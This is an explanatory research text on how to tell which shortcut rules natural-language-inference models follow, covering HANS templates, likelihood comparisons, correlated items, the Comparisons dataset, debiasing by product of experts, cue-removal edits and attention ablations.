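A likelihood comparison tests which of two rules makes the observed answers more probable. If there are only two possible answers, and a model following a rule slips at random with probability e < ½, then each answer that matches the rule has probability 1 − e and each one that doesn't has probability e. If the slips are also independent, a given sequence of answers with k matches and m mismatches has probability (1 − e)^k · e^m.

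Items on which the two rules agree contribute the same factor to both probabilities, and this factor cancels in the likelihood ratio. On a discriminating item, the answer matches one rule and contradicts the other, so it multiplies the likelihood ratio by (1 − e)/e in favour of the matching rule. This shifts the log-likelihood difference by ln((1 − e)/e).

With e = 0.1, each discriminating item shifts the log-likelihood difference by ln 9, or about 2.2. If eight of ten such items favour the overlap rule and two favour the noun-order rule, the overlap rule has a net advantage of six items. The difference is then 6 × 2.2, or about 13.2, so the answers are 9⁶, or about 530,000, times as probable under the overlap rule as under the noun-order rule.

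That number depends heavily on the slip rate. With e = 0.3, the same answers are only about 160 times as probable under the overlap rule. We can estimate e from a model's deviations on items where the rules agree, but these items don't favour either rule as long as both have the same slip rate.

Also, a large ratio shows only that one rule fits better than the other, not that it is right. If the ten items had split 5 to 5, both rules would fit equally well, but both would probably be wrong. A model that followed either one with a 10% slip rate would produce five or more slips in ten items only about 0.2% of the time.

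### Repeated templates and mixed rules

Both analyses can give far too much confidence if they count every item as a separate test. HANS has 1,000 items per template, and a model often makes similar predictions for them because only the nouns and verbs change. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) reports that these predictions are highly correlated, and links the correlation to the large variation in models' scores. Scores are much more stable on SNLI-hard, a challenging set not built from synthetic templates.

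A standard formula estimates how many independent items would give as much information as n correlated items: n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the answers to any two of them. If ρ is 0.1, then 1,000 items give about as much information as 10 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they give about as much as two. Adding more items from the template would hardly help, because the estimate can never exceed 1/ρ.

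In the likelihood comparison, 1,000 items from one template, split 800 to 200, would produce a log-likelihood difference of more than 1,300. That is far too large if those items provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. Researchers should use many templates with a few items each and estimate uncertainty from the variation between templates.

Results for each template can also reveal a mixture of rules. Suppose a model follows the overlap rule on half of the templates and the noun-order rule on the rest. A single regression on all the answers would show a moderate effect for both cues, as if the model weighed both on every item. Separate regressions for each template would show that the model uses only one cue on each, provided that every template includes both values of both cues.

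Research on the balance scale has the same difficulty. In *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015) object that Siegler's scoring includes no statistical model of error and can miss rules that nobody listed in advance. They used latent class analysis, which groups children by similar answer patterns and estimates the number of groups. They found nine groups among 779 children who took a paper test. Six corresponded to fairly clear rules, including Siegler's Rules I, II and IV. The other three were too inconsistent to describe by a rule.

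An online game with a 20-second time limit, rewards, and feedback after every answer gave a different result. The answers of 566 children formed four groups, none of which matched Rules I, II or IV. The children also tended to do better when the products of weight and distance differed more between the two sides. A rule that compares only which side has more weights or greater distance doesn't predict this, because it treats all problems of one type alike.

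Schapiro and McClelland argue that even the change from Rule I to Rule II is usually gradual. Their neural network, which contains no explicit rules, reproduced nearly all the data that other researchers had taken as evidence of a sudden switch. A system that weighs cues by degree can therefore fit a yes-or-no rule well. In NLI, researchers could look for this kind of weighing by varying the number of new words in the hypothesis while keeping the label and other cues fixed. A strict overlap rule predicts a change only between no new words and one, while a graded rule predicts further changes as more are added.

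### The Comparisons dataset

*Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019) used a partly crossed set to find several rules in one model. Its Comparisons dataset has three types of sentence pair, with 14,670 pairs of each type. The examples below all have the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man."

| Type | Entailed hypothesis | Contradicted hypothesis |
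|---|---|---|
| Same words | The woman is more cheerful than the man. | The man is more cheerful than the woman. |
| More/less | The man is less cheerful than the woman. | The woman is less cheerful than the man. |
| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman. | The woman is not more cheerful than the man. |

Within each type, the two hypotheses contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order can get at most half of the items right.

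The researchers tested InferSent, which processes words in order, and a bag-of-words model, which averages their representations. Both were trained on SNLI, where they scored 84.8% and 54.0% respectively. The next table gives their accuracy (%) on the new items.

| Type | Bag of words | InferSent |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| More/less | 30.2 | 50.4 |
| Not | 49.0 | 45.2 |

The bag-of-words model can fall below 50% by answering "neutral", which is never correct here. If the labels are equally common, its 30.2% accuracy implies that it answered "neutral" on about 40% of the more/less items. InferSent's higher score doesn't prove that it uses word order, since a model could get from 30% to 50% just by answering "neutral" less often.

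InferSent had almost the same accuracy on the first two types but gave opposite answers. It labelled nearly all the same-word pairs "entailment" and nearly all the more/less pairs "contradiction". It also labelled the "not" pairs "contradiction" most often. The same-word results alone would fit a constant bias toward "entailment", but the other two types rule that out. Length can't explain the reversal between the first two types, because all their sentences have eight words.

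Dasgupta and colleagues attribute the answers to three rules. High overlap makes InferSent less likely to predict contradiction, while a pair of opposites such as "more" and "less", or an added negation, makes it more likely. They then checked whether InferSent could have learned these rules from SNLI.

High overlap is associated with entailment, as expected. Among the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the highest overlap, 50.8% are entailments, 40.7% are neutral and only 8.5% are contradictions. This better explains why InferSent avoided "contradiction" on the same-word pairs than why it chose "entailment" over "neutral".

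The evidence for negation is stronger. Contradictions make up 58.4% of all SNLI pairs with a negation word. Among the 10,000 pairs with the highest overlap, they make up 24.8% of all pairs but 60.0% of the pairs with a negation word.

In SNLI as a whole, 61.2% of pairs with opposites are contradictions. In a high-overlap subset, only 28.9% of such pairs are contradictions, while 34.3% are entailments. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that this is because contradictions are rare at high overlap. They describe the subset as the top 10,000 pairs, but the percentages are consistent only with the top 1,000, where 8.5% of all pairs are contradictions. Opposites would then more than triple the share of contradictions, which supports their explanation. A model relying on this cue alone would still be wrong on most high-overlap pairs with opposites.

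The dataset also reverses the link between noun order and label, so that keeping the two people in the same order means entailment in the same-word pairs but contradiction in the other types. In the 2018 version of the study, Dasgupta and colleagues report that InferSent answered "entailment" more often to the contradicted "not" items than to the entailed ones. They suggest that a change in word order makes InferSent less likely to predict entailment. On same-word pairs, this tendency would produce correct answers and look like understanding. But the more/less items don't show it. If the labels are equally common, InferSent's 50.4% accuracy on them means it answered "entailment" slightly more often to the entailed items, where the order changes.

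The crossing is incomplete because adding "not" also adds a new word and makes the hypothesis longer. A control item could use "The woman is indeed more cheerful than the man", which adds a word but no negation.

### Memorised items or cues in the hypothesis

Crossing also helps separate rival explanations of where a model's answers come from. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used crossing in November 2026 to ask why language models still do well on MNLI after the nouns are deleted. The models might have memorised the items during pretraining, or they might use cues in the hypothesis that survive the deletion, such as negation words.

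The study's newly written items rule out memorisation, because their premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. The researchers also excluded any premise that shared a sequence of 13 words with the training text they could search. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers. Removing items with disputed or problematic labels left 168 items in the style of MNLI and 148 without its best-known cues.

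They tested each style with two kinds of deletion. One removed the nouns but kept negation and other function words. The other kept only nouns and verbs, removing the function words that carry many of the cues. If the models rely on these cues, removing nouns should hurt performance less on MNLI-style items than on the others, but that advantage should disappear when the function words are removed.

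The score is the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance)/(original accuracy − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33.3%. A model that drops from 93.3% to 63.3% has gone from 60 points above chance to 30, so R is 50.

Deleting words can also push a model toward one answer. With nouns deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the original MNLI items, up from 52%. To correct for this, the researchers averaged the model's score for each label over all items, subtracted that average from the label's score on each item, and chose the label with the highest result. This removes a constant preference without using the correct answers. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on MNLI, the correction raised R from 22% to 49%, so answer bias had hidden more than half of the apparent robustness. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 didn't provide label scores,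 so their results below are uncorrected.

The table gives R (%) on the new items. The last column adds the advantage of MNLI-style items without nouns to the advantage of cue-free items with only nouns and verbs.

| Model | MNLI style, no nouns | Cue-free, no nouns | MNLI style, only nouns and verbs | Cue-free, only nouns and verbs | Size of reversal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 | 47 |
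| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 | 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 | 34 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 | 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 | 41 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free items (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, the seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items (62–74%) than on the MNLI-style items (42–59%).

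General difficulty could explain either difference alone. MNLI-style items could survive the loss of nouns because they are easier overall, and cue-free items could survive the second deletion for the same reason. But the two styles cannot each be easier overall than the other, so general difficulty cannot explain the reversal. Memorisation cannot explain it either, because none of the models had seen the items.

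The original MNLI and ANLI items also gave little sign that memorisation helps. The researchers compared items whose premises appear in a searchable collection of pretraining text with items whose premises don't. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance. This evidence is weaker for the hosted models, whose training data are unknown.

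Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that the two styles differ in more than their cues. The cue-free hypotheses are longer, for example. Length alone would not obviously produce a reversal, but the type of extra words could. If cue-free hypotheses carry more of their meaning in nouns and verbs, deleting nouns would reduce performance on them more, and keeping only nouns and verbs would reduce it less. The results would then look the same even if the models used no shortcut.

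Comparisons within one style avoid most of this problem. The researchers split the MNLI-style items by whether a simple classifier could label them from the hypothesis alone. When the nouns were deleted, models lost 11 to 28 points less on the items the classifier got right than on the others. This difference was reliable for seven of the eight models. On the original MNLI items, Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models also showed the reversal, losing less on the items the classifier got right when nouns were deleted, but 2.3 to 4.4 points more when only nouns and verbs remained. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no such pattern on MNLI, so the case for cues is strongest for those three open models. A new set in which the two styles have equally long hypotheses, with the same number of nouns and verbs, would test that case more directly for the other models.

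## Can retraining, editing inputs or looking inside the model decide between rules?

These methods can sometimes decide between rules, but only when the rules predict different results from the same change. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like items to BERT's training data, its errors on HANS disappeared. That doesn't show which rule had caused the errors, because the new items contradict all three candidates: the overlap rule, the subsequence rule and a general preference for "entailment". Removing one suspected cue while leaving the others in place would be more informative, but it is hard to do.

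### Adding HANS-like items to the training data

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new items from the 30 HANS sentence types, added them to MNLI and retrained their four models. BERT then scored 100% on all six groups of HANS items, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. BERT's accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. These models could evidently learn the distinctions in HANS but had not learned them from MNLI alone.

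The DA model ignores word order, which makes it a useful control. After retraining, its accuracy on non-entailed items was 26% for lexical overlap, 74% for subsequence and 100% for constituent. It also got 96% of the entailed constituent items right, so words such as "unless" and "probably" must be enough to solve the constituent group. BERT's perfect score on that group is therefore no evidence that it had learned any grammar.

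A model could also have memorised the 30 sentence types. To test this, McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT five times, each time withholding six types and testing on those six. The table shows its accuracy (%) on some of the withheld types.

| Withheld type | Correct | Trained on MNLI only | Trained on MNLI and the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | N | 0 | 100 |
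| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. → The senator saw the actor. | N | 1 | 93 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | N | 8 | 84 |
| The senators paid in the office danced. → The senators paid in the office. | N | 0 | 7 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | N | 50 | 100 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | E | 100 | 3 |
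| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | N | 0 | 0 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | E | 100 | 0 |

The first three rows show that BERT learned more than the sentence types it had seen. The "unless" and "because" items, withheld in the same run, suggest that it also picked up a new shallow rule. It rejected the opening clause almost every time, whichever word introduced it.

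The results for passives are harder to interpret. When McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives from the training data but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT's accuracy on the entailed ones fell from 100% to 0%. They suggest that BERT may have learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise is passive. In another run, they withheld the non-entailed passives and kept the entailed ones, and BERT got all the withheld items wrong. It might have learned the opposite rule, but it had also failed on these items before retraining, so its old tendency to answer "entailment" would explain the result too.

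A rule about noun order could explain both zeros. Training on the swap items, which stayed in the data in both runs, teaches a model to reject a hypothesis that reverses the two nouns. Entailed passives reverse them and non-entailed passives don't, so a model that applied this rule to the withheld passives would get both types wrong. Researchers could separate the two explanations in the first run with the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists yesterday" and the hypothesis "The authors were supported by the tourists." A model that rejects everything after a passive premise would label this pair "non-entailment", while one that relies on noun order would label it "entailment".

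Some of the improvement carried over to sentences unlike those in HANS. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparison sentences from a 2018 study by Dasgupta and colleagues, such as ones about whether a cat is nastier than a dog. With all 30 types in the training data, accuracy on the short non-entailed items rose from 28% to 73% and stayed at 100% on the entailed ones. A general shift toward "non-entailment" would have lowered accuracy on the entailed items. Accuracy on long non-entailed items rose only from 26% to 33%.

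Retraining on counterexamples therefore gives clearer evidence of what a model can learn than of how it made predictions before. The smaller study by Min and colleagues, which added only subject-object swaps, has the same limitation.

### Correcting for one suspected cue

Another approach keeps the training data but reduces the reward for using a particular cue. If overlap causes the errors on HANS, correcting for overlap should help more than correcting for something else. He, Zha and Wang (2019) made this comparison in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, using a form of product of experts.

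They first trained a weak model that sees only limited information, then froze it and trained the main model in combination with it. Suppose the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 90% and the main model gives each of the three labels one third. The combined probability of the correct label is then 90%. The training signal that raises the main model's score for this label is proportional to the remaining error, which is 0.10 here and would be 0.67 without the weak model. They used only the main model at test time.

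One weak model received only the hypothesis, so it had no information about overlap. Another received both sentences as unordered words. The third used hand-built cues, including the shared words, the proportion of words in common, negation words and the difference in length. The table gives BERT's accuracy (%) on non-entailed items, then on entailed items. These figures are calculated from the paper's F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error.

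| Training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 / 99 | 0 / 100 | 6 / 100 |
| Corrected for hypothesis-only cues | 69 / 96 | 14 / 98 | 26 / 100 |
| Corrected for unordered words | 66 / 91 | 18 / 95 | 26 / 97 |
| Corrected for hand-built cues | 62 / 87 | 27 / 96 | 47 / 94 |

He and colleagues conclude that the hand-built correction works best because it captures word overlap. The subsequence and constituent results support this. But on the lexical overlap items, the hypothesis-only correction did better on both entailed and non-entailed items, even though its weak model could not detect overlap. The difference may be partly chance, since copies of BERT vary widely on these items. Even so, a correction with no overlap cue removed most of the errors that people attribute to overlap.

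Ravuru and Srivastava report a similar result. They corrected BERT for individual words associated with a label, and such single-word cues cannot express overlap between two sentences. In the one training run with this correction, BERT scored 40% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, compared with an average of 10% after ordinary training. Correcting for a set of cues that included overlap gave an average of 54%, but the three runs ranged from 37% to 75%.

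Perhaps any correction of this kind helps by shifting emphasis from easy training examples to hard ones. Longer training could also have helped in the study by He and colleagues, because the corrected BERT models made eight passes through the data and the ordinary one made four. Bandel and colleagues found that longer training alone reduced errors on the lexical overlap items. Training time doesn't affect the comparison between corrections, because they all used eight passes.

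The hand-built correction also combines overlap with length and negation, so its advantage on two of the groups can't be attributed to overlap alone. Using a separate weak model for each cue would give a clearer answer. As with other debiasing methods, some of the gain may come from a shift in answer bias. The clearest example is the order-blind model DA, whose accuracy with the hand-built correction rose from almost zero to 19% on non-entailed lexical overlap items but fell to 79% on entailed ones.

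A cruder correction produced a new rule. He et al. removed every training example that the hand-built weak model got right and trained BERT on the rest. BERT then answered "non-entailment" to nearly all HANS items. This was probably because most of the pairs in which high overlap goes with entailment had been removed, leaving high overlap associated with non-entailment.

### Training on data that fit two rules

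The studies above start with a dataset whose cues are already mixed together, but in *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the ambiguity themselves. They trained RoBERTa models to sort sentences into two classes, using data that fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "ing" and contained the word "the", and every sentence in the second class had neither feature. The test sentences had one feature without the other, so each model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

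Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 tasks. The score is 1 if a model always follows the grammatical rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule and 0 if its answers favour neither. A model that gives the same answer to every sentence also gets 0, so response bias can't be mistaken for either rule.

Before each comparison, Warstadt and colleagues checked that the model could learn each feature when no other feature predicted the class. A model that can't identify main verbs, for example, can't use a rule that depends on them. Most models passed this check, including many with little pretraining, but the 12 models pretrained on a billion words or fewer still mostly used the surface rule. Only the public version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, consistently tended toward the grammatical rule, and it still used the surface rule much of the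 time.

The preference also depended on the surface cue. Most models relied on grammar rather than sentence length, but they strongly favoured capitalisation (whether the sentence was in title case) over grammar. In a task that paired capitalisation with irregular past-tense verbs, however, the public RoBERTa switched to the grammatical rule when 10 of 10,000 training examples contradicted the capitalisation rule. Models pretrained on 100 million or a billion words needed about 100 such examples.

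*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) applies the same idea to pretraining. It uses two equally sized versions of Wikipedia text in each of four languages. One version includes the sentences that favour a rule based on grammatical structure over one based on linear order, and the other leaves them out.

To compare the overlap and subsequence rules with this design, researchers could train a model on NLI pairs in which every hypothesis that fully overlaps with its premise is also an unbroken stretch of it. They would then test the model on pairs with full overlap but no unbroken stretch. The result would show which rule the model tends to learn when the training data allow both, but not which rule a model trained on MNLI follows, because MNLI contains some pairs that fit one rule but not the other.

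### Editing out the cue

Editing the input tests a model that is already trained. UNMASK, an automated method by Ravuru and Srivastava, starts with a language model that reads MNLI pairs without their labels and proposes possible cues, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One line checks whether the two sentences share more than two words. The researchers then removed faulty and duplicate proposals, which cut the number of candidates from 625 to 172.

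A statistical check then keeps cues that are associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part. A second check screens the ten highest-ranked cues for overuse of the associated label on pairs where that label is wrong. All ten passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

In the last step, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the cue but should preserve the correct label. The cue's code checks that the cue is gone, and another language model labels the edited pair without seeing the intended answer. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as confirmed if removing it lowers the tested model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically reliable.

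The edits confirmed that BERT relies on nine cues and RoBERTa on six, and ruled out others that the screen alone would have suggested. The table shows six of the ten cues, with the average change for BERT.

| Cue | Associated label | Edited pairs | Change in probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | entailment | 188 | −13.2 | both |
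| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "Always" or a similar word in the premise, "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The last cue has the strongest association with its label in the data. Removing it changed BERT's answers about as much as removing a negation word did, but the test used only 27 edited pairs and had roughly a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Ravuru and Srivastava treat the cue as a case where a model does not use a strong correlation, but it is safer to say that the test did not confirm its use.

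UNMASK's main weakness for deciding between rival rules is that, by default, it removes several cues at once when they occur in the same pair. In one example, the premise describes Nepalese temples and the hypothesis denies that they may take the form of a pagoda because "no one knows this construction style". A single edit removed four cues, so a drop in the probability of "contradiction" could come from any of them.

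The three overlap cues have the same problem, since rewording a hypothesis can remove them all. Rewording will usually also break up any long stretch of words copied from the premise. None of the ten cues is an unbroken stretch or a complete phrase, so the results can't separate the three rules that HANS was built to test. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured drop is an upper limit on each cue's effect, but this holds only if the edit's other changes push the model in the same direction. If an edit also removes a cue for a different label, the two effects may partly cancel out.

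They tried a stricter version, which removes one cue and preserves the others, only on a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. There, one of the ten cues was no longer confirmed for BERT. A similar test on HANS could compare two edits to the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced" and the hypothesis "The lawyer danced." Inserting "often" before "danced" in the premise removes only the unbroken stretch, while changing "lawyer" to "attorney" in the hypothesis also removes full overlap. If only the second edit makes "entailment" much less likely, overlap is the better explanation.

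The test also depends on how narrowly the code defines a cue. In the temple example, the edited hypothesis says that the temples "cannot" use the pagoda form. The code counts "can't" as a negation word but not "cannot", so it treats the negation as removed. A model that responds to negation in general might hardly change its answer, and the test would then underestimate the model's reliance on negation.

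Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on film reviews. The edits confirmed none of the 13 cues they could test, most of them words such as "excellent". They expected this, because such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. But the edited reviews had to stay positive or negative, so other words could still convey the same opinion. The result therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but it could still rely on sentiment words as a class.

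Edits can also change the correct label by accident. A human reviewer checked 50 edited NLI pairs and found that five no longer clearly had the original label. If an edit turns an entailment into a neutral pair, a model that classifies the new pair correctly should give "entailment" a lower probability, perhaps by nearly 100 points. If this happened in 10% of the pairs, it would lower the average by up to 10 points, which is most of the drop for the overlap cues. The reviewer considered all five cases borderline, so the real distortion is probably much smaller, but it acts in the same direction as the effect the test is meant to detect.

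### Switching off parts of the model

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, adding a negation, as in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", nearly always shifted the models' scores toward the right word, but often not far enough. The models may process negation too weakly, or they may process it well enough while another mechanism favours words associated with "amphibian".

To compare them, Zhou and colleagues used an ablation, disabling part of each model's attention, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, and measuring how the answers changed. From a chosen layer onward, they let each position receive information only from itself and the start of the text. With the best layer for each model, accuracy on the negated sentences rose from 45–58% to 64–69%.

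Disabling attention cannot give a model a new ability to process negation. If its answers improve, the remaining parts must already have carried useful information, and the disabled parts must have interfered with it. Alternatively, the ablation might remove information about which animals are amphibians, so that the model chooses "dog" over "frog" because dogs are more common in text. But the model would then also do worse on the sentences without negation. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on those sentences stayed close to normal, which makes this explanation unlikely.

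Disabling attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time gave more specific evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, disabling it around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated sentences, while disabling it around layer 17 increased accuracy. Disabling it in much later layers had little effect. In more than 80% of the examples, the output of attention in the middle layers also favoured words related to the negated meaning, such as "solid" for "not gas". The opposite effects of nearby layers fit two competing mechanisms well and are hard to explain by a missing ability alone.

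Even with the ablation, the models score far below the 92% or more they reached without negation, where chance is 50%. Competition therefore explains part of the failure, and weak processing of negation may explain the rest. The measured gain is also somewhat larger than it would be on new sentences, because the best layer was chosen on the same sentences used to measure the gain.

The main experiment also doesn't isolate one shortcut. For Llama, the best setting disabled attention in the last 16 layers, and each change altered the input to everything after it. Some of the disabled attention may have favoured associated words, and some may have done unrelated work. The experiment tested sentence completion, so the results don't show whether the same mechanism affects the models' NLI answers.

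Ravuru and Srivastava tried a related intervention on NLI using LEACE, which removes information about chosen cues from a model's internal activity so that a linear classifier can no longer detect them. BERT's accuracy rose from about 5% to 40% on the non-entailed HANS items but fell from about 99% to 72% on the entailed ones. It also lost about 15 points on MNLI. The erasure may have weakened an overlap rule, but it also damaged something BERT needed for ordinary inference. This is unsurprising, since a model has to compare the words of two sentences even when it interprets them correctly.

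A more selective ablation would correct the non-entailed items with full overlap and barely change the answers to entailed items or to items without full overlap. If it corrected the subsequence items but not the subject-object swaps, the disabled part would probably be involved in matching word sequences. If it corrected both, a broader default based on word overlap would be more likely.
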